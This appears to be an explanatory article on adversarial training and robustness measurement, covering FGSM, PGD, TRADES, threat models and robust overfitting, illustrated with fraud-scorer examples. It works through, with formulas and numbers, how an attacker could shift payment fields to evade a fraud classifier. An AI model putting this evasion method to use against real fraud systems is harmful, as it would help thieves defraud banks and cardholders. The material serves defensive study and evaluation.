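# Adversarial training with generative models, and how the robustness it gives is measured

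## Crafted inputs, decision systems and the basic measures

Adversarial training makes machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. During training, developers produce inputs that mislead the model and teach it to classify them correctly. These inputs can come from an optimisation algorithm or from a generative model, which learns the patterns in a body of data and produces new examples. Much of the research concerns images, where a change too small to see can make a classifier choose the wrong label, but malware scanners, fraud scorers and content filters are also targeted by people who profit from their errors. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most proposed defences are soon shown not to work, and they attributed much of the problem to the difficulty of testing defences properly.

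*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a thief might use a stolen payment card. The bank checks each payment with hand-written rules and a trained classifier, and blocks both the payment and the card if either marks the payment as fraud. The thief can choose some fields, such as the amount, and can see but not change others, such as the card number. The thief normally cannot see the running totals that the bank computes from the past transactions of the card and of the shop's terminal. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) makes a similar division for loan applications, where an attacker can often alter fields such as self-reported income and device data, but not date of birth or account age.

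The classifier scores each payment, and the bank stops those that score above a threshold its staff have chosen. The classifier, the threshold and the resulting action together make up the decision system. A crafted input is one that a person has deliberately changed or written to make that system decide wrongly. Image researchers call it an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the standard illustration, a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly until someone makes changes too small for a viewer to notice.

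A defence can make the scorer block a fraudulent payment even when the thief has chosen the amount to evade detection, or it can flag that somebody has tampered with the fields, regardless of the scorer's decision. A defence that succeeds at one may fail at the other. For example, a loan applicant who rounds up their income has manipulated the input, but the loan may still be sound. A scorer may also block a doctored payment for reasons unrelated to the doctoring.

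### The threat model and the budget

No system resists an attacker who can do anything, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues add that without a threat model, the claim is either unfalsifiable or trivially false.

Let $C(x)$ be the classifier's decision on an input $x$ whose true label is $y$, and let $x'$ be the crafted version of $x$. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the goal of an untargeted attack is any wrong answer, $C(x') \neq y$, while the goal of a targeted attack is $C(x') = y^*$, where $y^*$ is a class the attacker has chosen. With only two classes, fraud and genuine, these goals are the same, but the direction of the error matters because the thief gains only when fraud passes as genuine.

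Attackers differ in how much they know about the system they attack. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including training data and model architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Any attacker between these two is grey-box. The thief described by Lunghi and colleagues is a grey-box attacker who may know how the bank builds its features but not the weights of the trained classifier, which change over time.

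Carlini and colleagues would object to that assumption. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in cryptography that a designer should assume the enemy knows the whole mechanism except a small, replaceable key. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires somewhat less: a compelling threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and submit queries. Lunghi and colleagues reply, in effect, that a skilled fraudster might extract any given secret but could not do so cheaply enough to threaten the system at scale. Both positions seem right for different purposes. Robustness against a white-box attacker carries over to weaker attackers, but the converse fails, so a guarantee should rest on a white-box test. Such a test is probably too pessimistic for estimating what card thieves will actually steal next year. Queries are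 also risky for thieves, because each one is a live attempt at fraud and a failed attempt can lose them the card.

Capability is the hardest part to state. Some attackers corrupt the training data before the model exists; the concern here is with evasion, where the attacker changes only the inputs to a finished system. The usual formal device is a perturbation set $S(x)$, containing every version of $x$ that the attacker could submit:

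$$S(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon,\ \text{fixed fields unchanged}\}$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $\|\cdot\|_p$ is a norm, which measures the size of a change. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) lists the ones in common use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel of an image, each by at most $\epsilon$. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 measure counts how many coordinates differ.

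A doctored transaction from *Foe for Fraud* (2025) illustrates these measures. The attack moved the time field and the first six abstract features by 2.2 each. Over those seven coordinates, the change is 2.2 in ℓ∞, about 5.8 in ℓ2 (2.2 times the square root of 7) and 7 in ℓ0. A shift of 2.2 is tiny relative to the time value of 48,884 but large relative to a feature value of −0.77, which became 1.43. This difference in scale explains the figures better than the paper's interpretation that attacks of this kind target the abstract features and leave named ones such as time nearly alone. Using one $\epsilon$ for all fields makes sense only once the fields share a scale.

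An attack also does not have to be small. Serban and colleagues point out that early work on spam filters allowed an attacker to rewrite every character of an e-mail. Image research keeps changes small on the assumption that this preserves the true label, and often also on the assumption that a person might look at the image. In card fraud, investigators look at only the few most suspicious payments, so Lunghi and colleagues drop imperceptibility from the attacker's goals.

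A success rate is meaningful only under a defined threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing rates across different ones. For example, if one system withstands 90% of ℓ∞ attacks at a given perturbation budget and another withstands 60% of attacks with no limit on perturbation size, those rates don't show which system is more robust.

### The feature vector and the thing behind it

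Those abstract features come from principal component analysis, which combines the original fields into new, uncorrelated ones. This also makes it unclear what a thief would have to buy, and where, to shift six of the features by 2.2 each. There may be no real payment that corresponds to the perturbed vector.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, formally distinguish feature-space attacks from problem-space attacks. A problem-space object $z$ is a real object such as a program, a PDF or a payment, and a feature mapping $\varphi$ turns it into the vector $x = \varphi(z)$ that the classifier takes as input. A feature-space attack searches for a vector $x'$ that the classifier gets wrong, while a problem-space attack has to produce a real object $z'$ that still does its job. For images the two are nearly the same,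 because the pixels are the input and anyone can save an altered picture. For software, $\varphi$ usually has neither an inverse nor a gradient, so an attacker can't work out directly from $x'$ which program to write. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Changing the program to alter one feature also tends to alter others, which they call side-effect features.

They ask anyone who designs such an attack to state four constraints:

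- which transformations are available (perhaps code can go in but not come out);
- what the object must still do afterwards, which for malware means still being malicious;
- whether it looks plausible to a human who inspects it;
- whether it survives preprocessing that has no machine learning in it.

Some attacks that seem sound in theory fail the last one. For example, an earlier attack on Android malware detection added entries to an app's manifest, the file in which the app declares its permissions, and a defender could undo it by removing permissions that the app never uses.

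Carlini and colleagues defend norm-bounded budgets by arguing that a model which fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. This argument is persuasive for images but much less so for fraud, because an ℓ∞ ball around a payment can be full of vectors that no thief could produce, and a model's failure on those vectors may cost the bank nothing.

### The measures, from one table of counts

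Suppose a bank tests its fraud scorer on 1,000 past payments, 900 genuine and 100 fraudulent (the counts are invented). It also runs a separate detector that flags signs of manipulation. The bank then uses an attack algorithm to rewrite the fields a fraudster could control in all 100 fraudulent payments, within a stated budget, and submits them again.

| Payments | Number | Scorer blocks | Scorer accepts | Detector flags |
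|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 900 | 18 | 882 | 9 |
| Fraudulent, as collected | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1 |
| The same frauds, rewritten | 100 | 30 | 70 | 60 |

In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of test inputs, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $A(x)$ is the attacked version of $x$. For honest customers, who do not attack, $A(x) = x$.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
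|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C(x_i) = y_i]$ | (882 + 80) / 1,000 = 96.2% |
| Robust accuracy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C(A(x_i)) = y_i]$ | (882 + 30) / 1,000 = 91.2% |
| Attack success rate | wrong decisions on attacked inputs / attacked inputs | 70 / 100 = 70% |
| Detection rate | flagged crafted inputs / all crafted inputs | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| False positive rate | flagged unmanipulated inputs / all unmanipulated inputs | (9 + 1) / 1,000 = 1% |

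The robust accuracy is 91.2% overall but only 30% on the frauds. The overall figure comes almost entirely from the 900 payments that nobody attacked. Researchers working with images usually attack every test input, so their robust accuracy doesn't mix attacked and unattacked inputs.

Robust accuracy in the strict sense counts an input as correct only if the decision stays right for every $x'$ in $S(x)$. An attack algorithm tries only some of these, so the measured value is an upper bound, and a weak attack can make it far too high. Random trials are weaker still. Carlini and colleagues note that a million of them have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. If the tester runs several attacks, an input should count as robust only when the decision stays right under all of them.

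The attack success rate depends on its denominator. Twenty of the frauds got past the scorer before anyone rewrote them, and in this example all twenty still do. If the bank counts only the frauds that the scorer originally caught, the attack succeeded on 50 of 80, or 62.5%. Carlini and colleagues observe that papers differ on whether the original input must have been classified correctly, so a rate quoted without its denominator can be several percentage points too high or too low.

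The detector's 60% detection rate also needs careful interpretation. Suppose the scorer already blocks 25 of the 60 rewritten frauds that the detector flags. The detector then catches 35 that the scorer missed, and another 35 pass both checks. The detector's false positive rate includes one unaltered fraud, which is an error for a manipulation detector even if the bank wouldn't mind the flag. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both its detection rate and its false positive rate. A detection rate therefore means very little on its own, since a detector that flags every payment has a detection rate of 100%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots detection rate against false positive rate at every threshold, and Carlini and colleagues recommend one for any defence that rejects inputs. The share of flags that are false alarms also depends on how rare manipulation is.

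### What can generate the attacks

Filling in the bottom row of the counts requires a source of rewritten payments. Besides direct optimisation, researchers use three kinds of generative model to produce attacks or training data.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator scores each sample it receives, near 1 for real training data and near 0 for the generator's output. Both train at the same time, the discriminator to tell the two sources apart and the generator to raise the discriminator's score for its samples. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, describe two ways this training can fail. If one network gets far ahead of the other, the training signal fades and learning stops. Even a balanced pair can suffer mode collapse, where the generator keeps producing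 a few high-scoring samples that don't reflect the variety in the data. Mode collapse is especially harmful for a defender, because a classifier trained on the output of a collapsed generator learns from only a few kinds of crafted input.

Diffusion models start from a process that destroys data. As *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains, one takes an image and adds a little random noise at each of many steps until only noise remains. *Sparse-to-Sparse Training of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the single step as

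$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\eta$$

in equivalent form, where $\beta_t$ sets the amount of noise at step $t$ and $\eta$ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution. Training consists of picking a step at random, noising a real example up to that step, and having a network predict the noise that went in; the loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. To generate, one starts from pure noise and uses the network's predictions to remove it step by step.

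A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It rests on the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of each token given those before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \Pr(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A language model is a network, now nearly always a transformer, trained to predict the next token in real text. To generate text, it draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it and repeats. A prompt fixes the opening tokens and so steers what follows, so a developer can request a thousand differently worded scam messages. Bauer and Bindschaedler note that GANs are awkward to apply to sequences of words.

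These training objectives favour outputs that resemble the training data, whether or not they fool a classifier. To get attacks from the model, someone has to train it on attacks, prompt it for them, or add the target classifier's errors to the objective.

### Where training on generated attacks came from

Training on adversarial examples is slightly older than GANs, and attacks on classifiers are older still. NIST traces them to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li and to work on spam filters in 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image, measured in ℓ2, that would make a network output a label of their choice, and they found adversarial examples for every sample they tried on every network they studied. They then kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually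 replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the training data of a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network's test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with a standard penalty on large weights and about 1.3% with dropout, another standard remedy for overfitting. The error fell only when they perturbed the outputs of the network's layers and trained the layers above on the result. This improvement was in clean accuracy, which is not evidence that the network resists attack.

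Each of those examples took an expensive optimisation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the method cheap. They argued that networks behave nearly linearly, so that thousands of tiny nudges, each in the harmful direction for its own pixel, add up to a large change in the output. One gradient calculation gives all the directions at once:

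$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

$J$ is the training loss and $\theta$ the network's parameters. This is the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, the most the ℓ∞ budget allows. In training, they weighted the losses on clean and attacked images equally and recomputed the attacks as the network changed.

On handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an ordinarily trained network got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%. Control networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size added still got 86.2% or 90.4% wrong, depending on the type of noise, so the benefit came from searching for harmful changes and not just from training on altered images.

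The 17.9% is an error rate against the attack used in training, though, and Carlini and colleagues later wrote that nobody had meant that attack, the fast gradient sign method, as a serious test of robustness. In Goodfellow and colleagues' own results, attacks computed on the ordinary network and then transferred to the adversarially trained one caused 19.6% error, slightly more than attacks computed on the trained network directly. White-box attacks, which are computed on the network they target, should do better than transferred ones. When they don't, the attack is probably failing to find inputs that the network would misclassify.

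## Training against worst-case inputs with projected gradient descent and TRADES

The fast gradient sign method takes one step and stops, so a network trained on its output may still fail elsewhere within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the single step with a repeated search. They also stated the goal of the training as an optimisation problem:

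$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} J(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

In the min-max objective, the inner maximisation holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and searches the perturbation set $S(x)$ for the version of the input with the highest loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of this highest loss over the data. Objectives of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

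If developers could solve the inner problem exactly, and the maximum loss on an input was close to zero, no allowed attack on that input would work. Solving it exactly takes far too much computation to do inside the training loop of a large network, so developers use an approximate search. Training then gives robustness against that search, and developers have to test or prove robustness against other attacks.

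### The worst case for a linear scorer

A linear scorer is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose a bank scales two fields of a payment and blocks the payment when

$$s(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$$

is positive. A fraudulent payment at (0.9, 0.5) scores 1.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.8, so the bank blocks it. With an ℓ∞ budget of $\epsilon$, the thief can lower $x_1$ by $\epsilon$, which takes $2\epsilon$ off the score, and raise $x_2$ by $\epsilon$, which takes off another $\epsilon$. No allowed change lowers the score by more than $3\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.2$ the score falls to 0.2 and the bank still catches the fraud. At $\epsilon = 0.3$ it falls to −0.1 and the payment goes through. The break-even budget is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

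For any linear scorer, the largest drop under an ℓ∞ budget is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ2 budget, it is $\epsilon$ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, here about $2.24\epsilon$. With an ℓ2 budget of $\epsilon = 0.3$, the same fraud would still score about 0.13, and the bank would catch it.

Training on the worst case amounts to subtracting that largest drop from the fraud's score before computing the loss. This favours scorers that depend less on fields the thief can change. A scorer that dropped $x_2$ and used $2x_1 - 0.5$ would give the fraud 1.3, and the thief could lower that score by at most 0.6 at $\epsilon = 0.3$. But it would also raise the score of a genuine payment at (0.5, 0.7) from −0.2 to 0.5, so the bank would block a payment it accepts under the original scorer.

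### Projected gradient descent, step by step

A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so no formula gives the worst input. Mądry and colleagues search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One round of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training inputs and move each to a random point within its budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and keep only the sign of each coordinate.
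3. Move every coordinate by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign, which is the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into $S(x)$. For an ℓ∞ budget this means clipping any coordinate that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, and resetting any field that the attacker can't change.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss at the final point with respect to the weights, update the weights, and go on to the next batch.

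Steps 2 to 4 in one line are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\Pi_{S(x)}$ is the projection.

For the earlier fraud at (0.9, 0.5), with $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the search might start at the random point (1.0, 0.3). Each step lowers $x_1$ by 0.1 and raises $x_2$ by 0.1, so after four steps the search is at (0.6, 0.7). The fifth step would take $x_1$ to 0.5, which is outside the budget, so the projection puts it back at 0.6 while $x_2$ reaches 0.8. The resulting point, (0.6, 0.8), is the worst input within the budget, with a score of −0.1. A single step of 0.3 from the original payment would have reached the same point, because the gradient's sign is the same everywhere for a linear scorer. A network needs the smaller steps because the harmful direction can change along the way.

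Step 6 treats the crafted input as fixed, although the worst input shifts when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions. At the exact maximum, the shift doesn't change the loss to first order, so the ordinary gradient there still gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions don't hold here, because their networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. As evidence that the method works anyway, they report that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily throughout training.

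They also checked whether PGD gets stuck at poor maxima. For each of several test images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points in the budget. The searches ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients would not find much better attacks, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. This is good evidence about gradient search, but they acknowledge that it can't rule out rare inputs with a much higher loss.

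### Why stored attacks do not work

Training on a stored set of attacks can fix one weakness by creating another, although it takes much less computation than recomputing the attacks as the model changes. In the linear scorer example, the stored attack is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose retraining on it gives the scorer $x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.5$. This catches the original fraud, with a score of 0.4, and the stored attack, with a score of 0.7. But the thief can now evade detection by lowering $x_2$ instead of raising it. The point (0.6, 0.2) is within the same budget and scores −0.5, so the retrained scorer misses it.

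Mądry and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, suggest that a stored set of adversarial images would be of little use by the end of training. Their PGD-trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Attack images computed on an ordinarily trained copy lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy only to 86.0%, but 20 steps of PGD run on that network itself lowered it to 45.8%.

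Training on freshly computed attacks can still fail if the search for them is weak. With a large perturbation budget, networks trained on the fast gradient sign method learned to handle the narrow set of images it produces but had no robustness to PGD.

### What PGD training achieved, and its cost

The CIFAR-10 network trained against seven steps of size 2, with a budget of 8 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. Its accuracy fell from 56.1% against one step to 50.0% against seven and 45.8% against twenty. A network trained on handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 random starts. Its accuracy dropped sharply at budgets only slightly larger than the one used in training, so a developer who underestimates the attacker's budget may get very little protection.

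Network size mattered more in PGD training than in ordinary training. Small networks that could learn the digits from clean images predicted the same class for every input when trained with PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain this by the shape of the decision boundary, which has to go around a whole box of inputs around each training point.

The inner loop is the main expense. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, put the slowdown at roughly a factor of $N$ for an $N$-step attack, since every step needs its own gradient. They went back to a single step, but started it from a random point in the budget. They trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested with 50 steps of PGD and ten random starts. All the runs below use the same general techniques for speeding up training:

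| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues' method is 4.6 points worse than PGD training in the same table, but takes less than a fifth of the time. That may still be worthwhile for a team that has to retrain every week. They describe the method as just as effective as PGD training, which is true if it is compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a different network and a weaker test.

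The two zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes robust only to the single-step attack. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an example in which, around the thirteenth pass through the data, accuracy against the one-step attack suddenly jumped and accuracy against ten-step PGD collapsed. A developer who monitored only the training attack would have mistaken this for an unusually large improvement.

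### TRADES: separating two kinds of error

PGD training computes its loss only on attacked inputs, so the developer cannot directly control how much clean accuracy to give up. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed a loss that allows this control and called the method TRADES, short for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization".

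They begin with two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and a scorer $f$ whose sign gives the decision. The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is 1 minus clean accuracy, and the robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$ is 1 minus robust accuracy in the strict sense, both taken over the whole distribution of inputs. An input that the scorer already gets wrong counts as a robust error too, because the attacker can simply leave it alone. The other robust errors are inputs that the scorer gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The probability of these is the boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$. No input belongs to both groups, so

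$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

For the 100 frauds in the bank's test, the natural error was 20%, the boundary error at least 50% and the robust error at least 70%.

Gradient descent can't minimise these probabilities directly, because the number of errors stays constant until a prediction changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound them with a surrogate loss $\phi$ that changes gradually with the score. One example is the hinge loss, $\phi(a) = \max(1-a, 0)$.

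The boundary error is the easier part to bound. If $x$ is within $\epsilon$ of the boundary, then some allowed $x'$ has a score of the opposite sign or zero, so $f(x)f(x')$ is zero or negative. Dividing by a positive constant $\lambda$ doesn't change the sign, and the hinge loss $\phi$ of zero or a negative number is at least 1. So the largest value of $\phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$ over the allowed $x'$ is at least 1 for every input that counts towards the boundary error. It is never negative for the other inputs, so its average over all inputs is at least as large as the boundary error.

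For the natural error, they use an existing result on classification-calibrated losses, a class in which a scorer can't reach the lowest average loss while deciding on the less likely label. Together the two parts give their theorem:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big)$$

Here $R^*_{\text{nat}}$ is the lowest natural error any scorer could reach, $R_\phi$ is the average surrogate loss, and $R^*_\phi$ is its minimum. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess loss into excess error, and for the hinge loss it is the identity.

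Zhang and colleagues also prove that no bound of this kind can be tighter for all distributions and all scorers at once, though their bound can still be loose on a given problem. When they tested it on telling the digit 1 from the digit 3, the left-hand side was about 0.006 and the right-hand side exceeded it by about the same amount. They took this small difference as evidence of tightness, but the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounded.

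### The loss that developers actually use

Dropping $\psi^{-1}$ and the constants leaves the binary form of the TRADES loss:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The first term penalises wrong decisions on clean inputs. The second penalises any allowed change to the input that moves the score towards the other side of the decision boundary, whether or not the original decision was right.

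For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace $\phi$ with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and move $\lambda$ outside as a factor of $1/\lambda$. They present this as a heuristic extension, so the theorem doesn't cover it. *SORA* (2026), on fast adversarial training, gives the form now in common use:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

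The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For clean probabilities $p_j$ and attacked probabilities $p'_j$ it is $\sum_j p_j \log(p_j/p'_j)$, which is zero when the two agree. The cross-entropy between the two equals this divergence plus a term that depends only on the clean prediction. The inner search therefore finds the same $x'$ whether it maximizes the divergence or the cross-entropy, though the weight updates differ somewhat.

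Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean input and 0.6 on the attacked one. The clean cross-entropy is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the divergence between the two predictions is about 0.23. With $\beta = 6$, the value Zhang and colleagues used for their best CIFAR-10 result, the TRADES loss is about 1.46, and nearly all of it comes from the change in the prediction. PGD training on the same attacked input would give a loss of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51.

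The inner search is still PGD, but it maximises the divergence between the model's predictions on $x'$ and on the clean input $x$, instead of the loss on the true label. At $x' = x$ the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so a search starting there would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from $x$ plus a little random noise.

Raising $\beta$ gave more robustness and less clean accuracy in their CIFAR-10 runs, which used a smaller network than their main result:

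| $\beta = 1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight on TRADES's robustness term from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On handwritten digits, the same range reduced clean accuracy by almost nothing.

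### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Zhang and colleagues constructed a toy distribution in which the cost is unavoidable. Inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which they divide into strips of width $\epsilon$. Every input in the first strip is negative, every input in the second is positive, and so on in alternation. They compare the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, with one that always answers "positive":

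| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always positive | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The Bayes classifier follows the strips exactly and makes no mistakes on clean inputs. But every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a strip with the other label, so an attacker can always change its prediction. The constant classifier is wrong on half the inputs, with or without an attack.

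As $\lambda$ grows towards infinity, the robustness term loses its influence and the TRADES objective tends towards the Bayes classifier. The objective tends towards the constant classifier as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, because the penalty for differences between predictions dominates. Setting $\beta$ very high has the same effect as making $\lambda$ very small, so it can produce a model that is stable but useless because it gives every input the same prediction.

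The example proves that the classifier with the lowest natural error can differ from the one with the lowest robust error. More data wouldn't help, since the Bayes classifier already labels every input correctly. The example does not establish that photographs or payments have this structure. Moving a toy input by $\epsilon$ can change its true label, yet the robust error is still computed against the original label. If the strips were $10\epsilon$ wide, only about 20% of inputs would lie within reach of a boundary, and the Bayes classifier would have lower natural and robust error than the constant one.

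Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) make a similar objection to such explanations in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They point out that image researchers choose changes too small for a person to notice, so people are already accurate and robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in clean error between PGD training and ordinary training narrowed as the number of labelled images grew, and they think it might disappear with unlimited data.

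Their explanation is that a model with too little data can get worse when it is given more correct information. Their smallest example is a linear regression with three weights. The training data determine only the third weight, and the learner picks the smallest weights that fit. If the true values of the first two weights are (1, 0), ordinary training sets them to (0, 0). Adding one correctly labelled point that constrains only the sum of the two weights, which must be 1, changes the solution to (0.5, 0.5). This is closer to the truth on the first weight but further away on the second. If the variance of the second input is more than three times that of the first, the error on ordinary inputs goes up. The problem disappears when there is enough data to determine both weights.

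The remedy they study is robust self-training. A developer trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, uses it to label a large unlabelled collection, and then runs adversarial training on everything. For linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that this never makes the standard error worse than the ordinary model's, and that the robust error equals the standard error. On CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional unlabelled images, the results were:

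| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Extra data improved both measures at once, which is hard to explain if the two are fundamentally opposed at this budget. But it didn't close the gap on clean images, where the better of the two self-trained models was still 3.4 points below ordinary training. The idea that unlimited data would close the gap is an extrapolation.

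The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the type of change used in training. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained against rotations and shifts instead of pixel noise, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, even without unlabelled data. They cite concurrent work by Min and colleagues, who proved in a simple model that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness persists with infinite data when the attacker can change the true label, but eventually vanishes when the attacker is weaker.

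The dispute seems to be mostly about the perturbation set. For small changes to photographs, Raghunathan and colleagues have the stronger case, and much of the lost accuracy probably comes from limited data. Fraud is harder to judge, because allowing large changes to a payment's amount and timing may turn a fraudulent payment into a vector that honest customers also produce. No amount of data would then let a scorer classify both correctly.

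### Robust overfitting

In 2019, TRADES looked like a large improvement on PGD training. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model under a similar 20-step attack and 47% or less for the other defences in their comparison. The TRADES model's clean accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' model. The method also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. Stronger attacks later lowered the TRADES model's robust accuracy, and the best models have since far exceeded it by using extra training data.

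Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that most of the improvement had a simpler explanation. As training continues, deep networks usually improve on test data, or at least get no worse. Under PGD training, however, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, continued training reduced robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5% at a budget of 4/255.

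TRADES overfits in the same way. When Rice and colleagues trained it to completion with its public code, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. The published figure came from an earlier checkpoint, while Mądry and colleagues had trained their model to completion. When Rice and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint for PGD training, that model reached 57.7% under the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, slightly above TRADES. The advantage attributed to the TRADES loss function therefore came largely from early stopping.

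Picking the checkpoint by its test score is a form of cheating, since it uses the test data to choose the model. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 training images to decide when to stop training. On a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that scored best on the test set. The difference is only 0.2 percentage points, so there is little excuse for choosing the checkpoint on test data.

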